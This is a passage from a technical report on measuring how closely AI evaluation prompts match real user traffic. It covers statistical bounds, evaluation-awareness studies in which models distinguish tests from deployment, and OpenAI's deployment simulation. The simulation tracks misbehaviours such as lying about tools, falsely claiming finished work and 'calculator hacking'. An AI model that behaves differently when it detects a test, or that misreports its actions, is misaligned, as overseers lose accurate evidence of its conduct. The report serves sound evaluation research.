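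One of their experiments offers some evidence of such a connection. They took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and four variants of ImageNet on which the classifier is less accurate. With samples of 150 images, the test's conclusions about which variants were farther from ImageNet agreed with the ranking by lost accuracy. However, the test used the classifier's own internal features, which are probably more closely tied to its errors than a separate encoder's embeddings are to a language model's errors.

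### What an edge count can bound

A graph-based certificate would start from the number of between-sample edges, R, and use the earlier result that the total variation distance, TV, lies between the Henze–Penrose divergence D and √D. To see when each limit is close to the truth, let f and g be the densities of test and traffic embeddings, and define at each position

r = |f − g|/(f + g)

The quantity r is 0 where the densities agree and 1 where only one source has any prompts. With samples of equal size, the average of r over the pooled prompts is TV, and the average of r² is D. Because r lies between 0 and 1, r² ≤ r, so D ≤ TV. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so TV² ≤ D.

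TV equals its upper limit, √D, when r is the same everywhere. For instance, a D of 0.0037 could mean that half of the pooled prompts come from regions where traffic is 13% denser than the evaluation set, and the other half from regions where the evaluation set is 13% denser. TV would then be 0.061. If the only difference were that traffic included a kind of request missing from the evaluation set, TV would be just under 2D, or about 0.007. An analyst who does not know how the distributions differ has to use √D.

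The estimate of D is 1 − 2R/N, where N is the total number of prompts. Its standard error is about 1/√N when the two distributions are equal. If R equals its expected value in that case, the estimate is zero and the 95% upper limit on D is 1.645/√N.

| Prompts in total | Upper limit on D | Upper limit on TV |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.037 | 0.19 |
| 20,000 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 200,000 | 0.0037 | 0.061 |
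| 2 million | 0.0012 | 0.034 |
| 270 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2.7 trillion | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

With 200,000 prompts, half of them evaluation prompts, the test could not rule out a TV of 0.06 even if the distributions matched perfectly. A failure rate of 0.1% in testing could then be more than 6% in use. The limit on TV is inversely proportional to the fourth root of N, so halving it takes sixteen times as many prompts. Using five spanning trees would reduce the limit at 200,000 prompts to about 0.04. These figures assume that R equals its expected value, but R falls below that value about half the time even when the distributions are equal, and the limit is then higher. To have an 80% chance of certifying that perfectly matched distributions are close, with one tree and 200,000 prompts, the developer would need a margin of 0.0056 on D, or 0.075 on TV.

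An equivalence test also depends on how much R varies when the distributions differ by the margin. Bhattacharya derives a normal limit for this case on nearest-neighbour graphs, assuming random sample sizes. The corresponding result for the spanning tree treats the positions of the points as fixed. For margins as small as those in the table, the standard error should be close to its value when the distributions match.

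### The assumptions behind the bound

The table assumes that prompts are independent, so several prompts from the same user would make the true limits wider. It also assumes that failures depend only on the embedding, which may not hold for long prompts whose endings the encoder cuts off.

The tree's estimate must also have negligible bias, which is hard to justify in hundreds of dimensions. The bias is zero when the distributions are equal, but a certificate has to be reliable when they differ. *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* proves that, for the smoothest densities it covers, the bias is at most of order N^(−1/(2d)) in d dimensions. Halving this bound takes about 65,000 times as many prompts in eight dimensions and about 10²³¹ times as many in 384.

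The actual bias could be far smaller than the bound, but it was large in Chen and Friedman's example of two shells in 100 dimensions. Their edge count would put TV below 0.24, even allowing for sampling error, while the true value is at least 0.51. Berisha and colleagues warn that for any fixed estimator, there are distributions for which the error shrinks arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows.

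Choosing a better statistic does not remove the need for assumptions. In *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, Hore and Barber (2026) prove that if a 95% upper confidence limit on TV is valid for every pair of distributions, then for continuous distributions it must equal 1, the largest possible value, at least 95% of the time. This holds in any dimension and at any sample size, even when the two distributions are identical.

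Suppose someone draws two trillion distinct prompts from one distribution and divides them at random into two equal lists. Evaluation prompts come from the first list and traffic from the second. The lists share no prompts, so TV is 1, and a model could fail on every prompt in traffic and none in the evaluation set. But samples of 100,000 from each list would almost always look like samples from a single distribution. A limit on TV that is valid for every pair of distributions has to cover this case, so it has to be 1 even when the distributions are identical.

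Lower limits on TV are much easier to get. One is the difference in how often any event chosen in advance occurs in the two sources, and *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) constructs others from classifiers trained to tell the sources apart. Without assumptions, then, data can show that a benchmark is at least some distance from traffic but can't set an upper limit on that distance.

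### Blurring and grouping

Hore and Barber propose a weaker distance that can be bounded from above using the data. They add random noise of scale h to every point and take the total variation (TV) distance between the blurred distributions. Their confidence limits on this blurred distance hold for all distributions and sample sizes. The blurred distance equals the TV distance when h = 0 and falls to zero as h grows, so any two distributions look close with enough noise.

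Blurring can hide the difference between prompts with opposite meanings, such as Frias's two trial instructions, "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug". Their cosine similarity is 0.9608, which puts them 0.28 apart if the embeddings have length 1. If one source contained only the first instruction and the other only the second, the TV distance would be 1, but blurring with Gaussian noise of standard deviation h = 0.28 in each coordinate would reduce it to 0.38. A small blurred distance therefore limits the change in a failure rate only if that rate varies little between prompts about h apart. Hore and Barber find that their method loses power when the dimension grows too quickly relative to the sample size, though it can still work if the data vary in only a few directions.

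Another way round the impossibility result is to sort prompts into a finite number of cells. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions* (2025) describes both this approach and the alternative of making structural assumptions about the distributions. Sorting prompts into cells makes differences within a cell undetectable, and using many cells requires a large sample. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) calculate how large in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*. With a million cells, and ignoring constant factors, distinguishing identical distributions from distributions with a TV of 0.05 takes about 200,000 prompts. But a developer needs a test that also accepts slight mismatches, because no benchmark matches traffic exactly. Accepting every TV up to 0.025 while still rejecting 0.05 takes about two million prompts or more.

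The number of samples a tolerant test needs depends on the distance it uses. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) notes that if one distribution is known, tolerating small chi-squared distances takes a number of samples proportional only to the square root of the number of cells. The chi-squared distance divides each squared difference by the cell's expected share, so it is small only when even rare cells match in relative terms. A benchmark that neglects rare requests would therefore not count as close to deployment traffic under this distance.

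### Who sets the margin

In medicine, regulations sometimes fix the margin, and explicit biological criteria often define when two drugs count as equivalent. None of these papers offers a comparable criterion for prompts. A developer who chooses the margin, especially after seeing the data, can make it wide enough to pass.

Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest margin that gives the test a desired power. For 80% power against distributions no more than θ′ apart, the margin is

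θ = θ′ + q₉₅ + q₈₀

where q₉₅ and q₈₀ are the 95th and 80th percentiles of the sampling noise. If θ′ is zero, the margin depends only on that noise, so the developer who collects the least data gets the widest margin. Such a margin measures how precise the data are, and it may be much larger than the difference users could accept. Liu and Gandy themselves say that margins chosen this way need a more intuitive interpretation.

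Zhou and colleagues use a reference pair, two distributions whose difference the analyst already considers acceptable. For prompts, the pair could be two consecutive months of traffic during which the failure rate barely changed. The developer would then test whether the evaluation set is as close to traffic as those two months are to each other. This standard is easier to explain than a number alone, but a different shift of the same size might affect failures much more.

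The developer could also base the margin on the claim it wants to make. If the model fails on 0.2% of test prompts and the developer wants to promise a failure rate below 1% in use, the gap can be at most 0.8 percentage points. Guaranteeing that for every kind of failure requires a TV of at most 0.008 and a D of at most 0.000064. By the calculation used for the table, this would take about 660 million prompts. People who rely on the evaluation, such as the hospital, are better placed than the developer to decide what gap they can accept. If the developer published the upper limit on the distance, instead of only a pass or a fail, each of them could apply their own margin.

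### Guarantees about named features

Most of these numbers are so large because TV covers every possible event. A developer who can name the events that matter needs far fewer prompts. Suppose the developer can reliably recognise prompts that contain a pasted medical record, and these make up about 10% of each source. With about 15,400 prompts from each source, two one-sided tests have an 80% chance of showing that the shares differ by less than one percentage point. If the benchmark is a fixed list, its share is known exactly, and about 7,700 traffic prompts are enough.

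If the benchmark leaves out a rare type of dangerous request, we only need an upper limit on its share of traffic. If none of 3,000 randomly drawn traffic prompts contains such a request, its share is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Even if the model fails on every such request, they add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. Setting a limit of the same size on all events at once would take 2.7 trillion prompts (last row of the table).

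The developer can also certify that several features are all within their margins, without lowering the level of each test. If the claim is false, at least one feature is outside its margin, and that feature has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of wrongly certifying them all is also at most 5%. Requiring every feature to pass lowers power. With 20 independent features, each with an 80% chance of passing when its shares are equal in the prompts and the traffic, all 20 would pass only about 1% of the time, so each test would need a larger sample.

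The guarantee is weaker when a classifier fails to recognise some cases of a feature. If it misses half of all medical records, finding none in 3,000 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.2% on their true share instead of 0.1%. The guarantee also covers only the features on the list. A graph-based test can help extend the list, because clusters of traffic prompts whose neighbours all come from traffic may point to kinds of request that nobody thought to include.

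## Benchmark prompts compared with real user queries

Most studies that compare evaluation prompts with real ones measure average similarities or train a classifier to tell the two apart. Their results suggest roughly how large the differences are in practice and what a graph-based test could add.

### AdvBench, HarmBench and ordinary chat

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur represented each prompt with the MiniLM encoder and, separately, with TF-IDF, which records how often a text uses each word and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the average similarities.

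| Pairs of prompts | TF-IDF | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Both from a benchmark | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| One from a benchmark, one a user query | 0.057 | 0.055 |

On average, benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to each other as they are to user queries. The gap appears with both TF-IDF, which represents only words, and MiniLM, which also reflects meaning, so it is probably not an artefact of one representation. Maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance also separated the benchmarks from the queries. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both samples onto many random lines and averages the distances between the projections.

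Kaur reports distances of 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and user queries. If these are sliced Wasserstein distances between embeddings of length 1, such small values can reflect a substantial difference, because projecting onto a random line in 384 dimensions preserves little of any difference. Even two samples concentrated at opposite points of the sphere would be only about 0.08 apart. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.003 with samples of this size. HarmBench is about as far from AdvBench (0.014 to 0.022) as it is from ordinary chat.

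Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, while traffic also contains deliberate attacks, including role-play, encoded and multilingual ones. A benchmark of harmful requests could therefore be far from ordinary chat but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

### How much real traffic differs from itself

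Seegmiller and Preum compared real prompts with other real prompts. They took 479,000 English opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and formed 192 pairs of prompt sets from different periods, user groups or places. For each pair, they drew 1,000 prompts from each set and applied four measures of shift.

MAUVE clusters the embeddings and compares how the two sets are distributed across the clusters. It is 1 when the sets match and near 0 when they barely overlap. The Δ-score is the probability that a random prompt from the second set is more typical of the first set than a random prompt from the first set is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU measures how many word sequences the sets share. Perplexity measures how poorly a model fine-tuned on the first set predicts the second.

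The last column of the next table shows how often a model fine-tuned on the first set lost to a model fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the second set. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Difference between the sets | Pairs | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 64 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% |
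| None (random samples) | 72 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – |

MAUVE clearly separates all three kinds of shift from the random samples, but user groups are no farther apart than random samples in perplexity.

A larger measured distance does not reliably mean a larger loss. Prompts differ least between user groups, as measured by MAUVE, yet the mismatched model loses almost as often between user groups as between places. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of comparisons at a MAUVE of 0.54. MAUVE between periods also averaged 0.54, but the mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons.

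Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. In the comparison across periods, the matched model trained on all months up to the test month, so its training data covered many of the same months as the other model's. For user groups and places, the two training sets came from separate sources. Heavy users may also have widened the gap. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but when they read a sample of prompts, they found one heavy user's template several times. If versions of a template appeared in both the matched model's training data and the test prompts, that model had an advantage from which we can infer little about the wider group.

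These figures could still serve as a reference for judging an evaluation set. A set with a MAUVE score of 0.3 against traffic, measured with the same encoder and sample sizes, would be farther from traffic than two periods of WildChat typically are from each other. The losses suggest that a MAUVE score cannot be converted into a change in failure rate.

### Why a classifier is a two-sample test

If two sets of prompts come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance at predicting which set a new prompt came from, so accuracy above chance is evidence that the distributions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test for samples of equal size. The analyst labels the prompts by source, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and counts its correct predictions on the rest. If the distributions are equal,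 this count has the same distribution as the number of heads in as many fair coin tosses.

With 1,000 held-out prompts, the test rejects the null hypothesis at level 0.05 when accuracy exceeds about 52.6%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, it would reject 94% of the time if the classifier's true accuracy were 55%. Using more prompts for training improves the classifier but leaves fewer for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also applied the method to conference papers from different fields, such as deep learning and neuroscience, and a small neural network detected the difference between fields in every trial with 138 to 394 held-out items.

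One of their classifiers labels each held-out item by a majority vote among its nearest neighbours in the training data. Schilling's nearest-neighbour test uses the same information but needs no separate training set. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) proves that, for several classes of distributions, tests that reduce each prediction to a yes or no and use only the accuracy need close to the smallest worst-case sample size that any test could achieve.

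Accuracy also gives a lower limit on the total variation distance, TV. When both sources are equally common, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, so an accuracy of a means that TV is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. Many studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an AUROC of A, the corresponding limit is

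TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A))

For any threshold on the score, the shares of evaluation prompts and real prompts above it differ by at most TV. The curve that plots one share against the other therefore stays within TV of the diagonal, so the area under it, A, is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2.

### Can models tell tests from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. Researchers study it because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Their experiments are also classifier two-sample tests, in which they either ask a model to judge whether a transcript comes from evaluation or deployment, or train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input.

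For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. They built on a study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on transcripts in which a model acts as an agent.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Their best probe scored 0.829 on a set of short test-like and deployment-like questions, but it was trained on questions from the same set. A probe trained on other data scored 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, so length explains little of the result.

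In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) probed six open models, using 100 WildChat prompts and 100 from an honesty benchmark in each test. Every model had at least one layer that separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7. Picking the best layer biases the score upward, but with 200 prompts, 0.7 is almost five standard deviations above the chance level of 0.5, which is too large a gap for that choice to explain.

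*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on 500 of Needham's chat transcripts, then 32 models on 5,733 prompts designed to separate a prompt's format from its purpose. The next table shows an AUROC from each study and the smallest total variation distance consistent with it, ignoring sampling error. The AUROC for Needham and colleagues is their best on all transcripts combined, and the one for Nguyen and colleagues is from the probe trained on other data.

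| Study | Items | AUROC | Smallest TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 746 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Needham and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 400 | 0.816 | 0.39 |
| Nayan and colleagues, chat transcripts | 500 | 0.714 | 0.24 |
| Heidari and colleagues | 200 | above 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Nayan and colleagues, format separated | 5,733 | 0.622 | 0.13 |

These limits apply to the collections the researchers assembled, which may not resemble any one developer's evaluation set or traffic. The transcripts also contain a model's replies, not just the user's prompts. Li and colleagues found that every judge rated transcripts with replies from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and that which model replied accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on the real transcripts. A developer who wants to compare prompts should therefore embed only what users and evaluators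 wrote.

Matching test tasks to real use can make tests much harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) logged their institute's use of a coding assistant, had a language model summarise the task in each session, and ran those tasks again in a simulated environment. When shown a real session and a simulated one, most models picked out the simulated one less than half the time, and the best did so 62% of the time. The models did better when the simulated sessions offered opportunities to sabotage safety research, which are rare in ordinary coding sessions.

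Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that evaluations using real prompts produce rates of evaluation awareness much closer to those in production traffic than traditional evaluations do.

### What a graph-based test would show on AdvBench

None of these studies used a graph-based two-sample test. Kaur's averages aren't enough to work out the result of such a test, but a rough calculation is possible for AdvBench.

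A minimum spanning tree can be built on the 520 AdvBench prompts pooled with the 9,089 queries. If the labels were random, about 28 edges would join two AdvBench prompts, 984 would join an AdvBench prompt to a query and 8,596 would join two queries. About 5% of AdvBench prompts would have another AdvBench prompt as their nearest neighbour.

The real share is probably much higher, because the prompts all ask for something harmful and, as Kaur notes of benchmarks in general, many come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. Suppose the share is half. The tree contains the edge from every prompt to its nearest neighbour, and two prompts can share such an edge, so at least 130 edges would join two AdvBench prompts. If the number of edges at a point has a variance of 10, the standard deviation of this count is about 6, so 130 is about 16 standard deviations above the mean. Even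 a share of one fifth would give at least 52 edges, nearly four standard deviations above the mean.

The generalized edge-count test would therefore almost certainly reject. The between-sample count gives weaker evidence. If AdvBench prompts had two edges each on average, 130 edges among them would leave 780 between the samples. That is 204 fewer than expected, a difference of about 3.2 standard deviations that a few large hubs could hide. Kaur does not report the average similarity between two user queries, so we also can't tell whether AdvBench is a narrow sample inside a broad one, where the between-sample count is least reliable.

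Rejecting the hypothesis that AdvBench prompts and chat queries come from the same distribution would be unsurprising, because every AdvBench prompt asks for something harmful. If 1% of chat queries do, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.99. The p-value would also be hard to interpret, as it is for any curated benchmark.

The graph would be more useful for finding individual prompts. The similarity of 0.055 is an average over about 8.4 million pairs from both benchmarks, so it could hide a few hundred close matches. An analyst could follow the between-sample edges to the queries that most resemble AdvBench prompts, then read them to see whether the chat sample contains real attacks and how their wording differs from the benchmark's. AdvBench prompts with no queries nearby would show which requests are rare or missing in the sample.

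A better test would compare AdvBench only with harmful requests from traffic, because the result is not obvious in advance. If 1% of the 9,089 queries were harmful, however, that sample would contain only about 90 prompts. The test might still detect a large difference, but a failure to reject would be weak evidence that the two sets of prompts are similar.

### Format and topic

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports a result that contrasts with Kaur's. Devbunova trained a probe to tell exam-style benchmark questions from real chat prompts, and it classified every AdvBench and HarmBench prompt as real use. AdvBench prompts are far from ordinary chat in topic, but like many chat prompts, they are short free-form requests. Whether AdvBench matches traffic therefore depends on which of these features the analyst compares.

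The same probe shows how much format can matter. Devbunova used 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 chat prompts, and matched their lengths because the median benchmark question had 248 characters before matching and the median chat prompt had 113. The table shows how often the probe classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Classified as evaluation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% |
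| Real chat prompts | 0% |
| Real chat prompts rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% |
| Free-form prompts from a dialogue benchmark | 0% |

Rewriting chat prompts in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark structure, had almost no effect on the probe, which had learned to recognise multiple-choice questions and similar templates. A second probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, classified only 7.2% of the rewritten chat prompts as evaluations and correctly classified every dialogue prompt. But all the dialogue prompts came from one dataset, so the probe may have just learned to recognise that dataset.

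Nayan and colleagues used the same design on more models. One model's AUROC fell from 0.676 on chat transcripts to 0.508 when format and purpose varied independently. The best model still reached 0.622, which is far above chance for a sample of 5,733 prompts, although traces left by the model that rewrote the prompts may explain some of the difference from chance.

For predicting failures, a difference between benchmark prompts and real queries should count if it changes how often the model fails, and a difference in topic often does. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic questions about a document collection with questions that people wrote in a survey. The synthetic questions covered the whole collection, while people mostly asked about a few administrative matters, such as class schedules and exam deadlines. A program that always returned the five most requested pages would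 find the right page for 54.5% of the survey questions and 23.3% of the synthetic ones. A system's score can therefore change a great deal with the mix of topics alone.

A mismatch in topics isn't a problem if the developer reweights the failure rates by topic, as in the hospital example. AdvBench contains too many harmful requests to represent all traffic, but this doesn't matter if the developer uses it only to estimate the failure rate on harmful requests. If such requests made up 0.5% of traffic and the model complied with 2% of them, they would add 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. Format still matters, because the 2% has to hold for harmful requests as users write them. The failure rate on AdvBench's plain requests may be a poor estimate of the rate on role-play or encoded attacks.

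Framing the same request differently can change the failure rate. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests under different framings. Models complied with 18.0% of the original requests on average, 12.2% when told that the situation was real and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

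But a model can detect a difference without changing its behaviour. In that study, the models that were best at recognising evaluations also changed their compliance least with the framing. Heidari and colleagues likewise found that a probe's score on a prompt barely predicted whether the model mentioned being tested. A high AUROC shows that two sets of prompts differ, but not how much failure rates differ between them.

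The most direct check is to rewrite each evaluation prompt in the style of user prompts, run the model on both versions and compare the failure rates. If the rates barely differ, the developer can disregard the difference in format and build the similarity graph on the rewritten prompts, so that any remaining separation mostly reflects topic. If the rates do differ, the rewritten prompts give the better estimate of the failure rate in deployment. The rewrites also need checking, because rewriting can introduce new differences. Devbunova's first multiple-choice rewrites contained stray answers, and the probe classified only 55–70% of them as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to about 95%.

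## Drawing test prompts from traffic: OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer can take evaluation prompts directly from traffic instead of rewriting them to resemble it. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI do this with a method they call deployment simulation. They take real conversations with the current model, have the model they are about to release write the next reply, and use the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. The evaluation set is a random sample of recent traffic, so it matches that traffic by design. The results therefore give some idea of how much matching the prompts helps and which errors remain.

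### How the forecast works

The method has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add them to the list.
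4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind and have a language model grade every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies with the same prompts and compare the rates.

Random sampling removes the mismatch with past traffic, apart from sampling error, but traffic can still drift afterwards. The method also simulates only one reply per conversation, so it misses how users would have reacted to the new model in earlier turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

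Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in the versions that reason before they answer. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or extremist material, and most of the others concern deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

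The sample leaves out a lot of traffic. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, programs that call the model through the API, and the coding agent Codex. The hospital chain in the earlier example would probably use a business account or the API, so none of its prompts would be in the sample. The check after release used the same filtered traffic, so even a perfect forecast would provide no evidence about the excluded conversations.

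### Direction and size of the changes

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an evaluation set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

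Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model gave a bad reply to the extremism prompts in that set, so the set could not predict a change. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, about as often as random guessing would be.

The simulation also forecasts the rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation probably arises because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, which a developer could also learn from the previous model's rates.

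Williams and colleagues preregistered a test of this alternative. They predicted that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of bad replies. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66, so the result did not support the prediction. The table shows rates for five categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

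| Category | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that the previous release's rates could not have shown. But it badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts, and the score gives more weight to common misbehaviours. Without that category, the simulation would have scored better on average. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is worse than using the previous release's rates, but it gives no reason to think the simulation is better overall.

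The simulation was closer than last release's rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine with smaller changes. The first group favours the simulation, because last release's rates are wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category in it. Before the release, a developer does not know which categories will change that much.

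The timing also affects how far these tests can be trusted. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They replaced those forecasts in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the data, they found two errors in the baselines. With those corrected, the simulation beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but they do not treat this result as confirmatory.

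### Separating changed prompts from a changed environment

A forecast can fail because users send different prompts after the release, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it replies to its own users in the simulation, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then

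forecast/actual = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)]

The first ratio compares results from the same model in the same simulated setting, so it measures the effect of different prompts. The second ratio compares results on prompts from the same deployment, so it measures the effect of the setting. The two effects can cancel. If different prompts halved a rate and the setting doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

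The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. With a perfect simulation of the setting, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulated setting must have lowered the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors came mainly from a difference between the software they used to sample replies and the software behind the real product. They have since corrected this difference.

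Comparing prompts could not have revealed this problem. Two identical conversations can have different failure rates when their tools or system settings differ, but an embedding of the conversation is the same for both.

A two-sample test could easily miss a change in prompts that shifts a misbehaviour rate by the comparatively small factor of 2.5. Suppose a misbehaviour rises from 10 to 25 replies in 100,000. A new kind of prompt on which the model always misbehaves could cause that rise while making up only 0.015% of traffic. With 100,000 prompts from each source, the tree test has an even chance of detecting a new kind of prompt only when its share reaches about 0.7%.

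Using more recent conversations might reduce this part of the error. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The simulation drew on a long window of past traffic, and Williams and colleagues now think the newest data might have been better.

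OpenAI has continued to use the method, including in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in July. Researchers simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and compared the simulated rates of disallowed content and misaligned behaviour with the real rates. For disallowed content, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and the errors were mostly consistent with sampling noise. For misaligned behaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large for noise to explain.

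To limit the effect of such errors, OpenAI compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's. If the setting halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. The comparison fails when the setting affects the models differently, as it might if only the new model relies heavily on a tool that the simulation handles badly. The simulation software had also changed so much since the previous release that OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the last of the five steps was missing for that model.

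### Forecasts from old public conversations

People outside OpenAI cannot sample its traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace it. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies in 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Misbehavior rates forecast from these replies differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

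Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is far too imprecise to guarantee a failure rate, but the real rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts still distinguish common failures from rare ones.

Six categories, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background, had errors about 37 times as large as the other categories. Sheahan and Carroll consider these six the most relevant to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. A few extreme cases probably account for this figure, because the average error over all misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat contains few tasks that use tools. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages,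 and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking, one of the six, at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use.

A graph-based test with samples of this size would almost certainly reject the claim that WildChat and 2026 traffic come from the same distribution. But a developer couldn't infer from that rejection whether the forecast would be off by a factor of two or fifty. A forecast can be accurate as long as the prompts that cause failures are about as common in both sources and the model responds to them similarly in both. The other prompts can differ in topic, length or style without affecting the failure rate.

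The simulation of GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations is the opposite case. Its prompts came from the right distribution by construction, so a valid test at level 0.05 would accept them 95% of the time. The simulated rate of calculator hacking was still wrong by a factor of at least eight.

Even artificial prompts may be enough to rank models. Sheahan and Carroll used a judge model to look for any misbehaviour in how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models on both lists, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions and handles uncertainty. If so, we can learn little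 from the agreement about the rare, serious failures that Petri targets. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured other OpenAI models.

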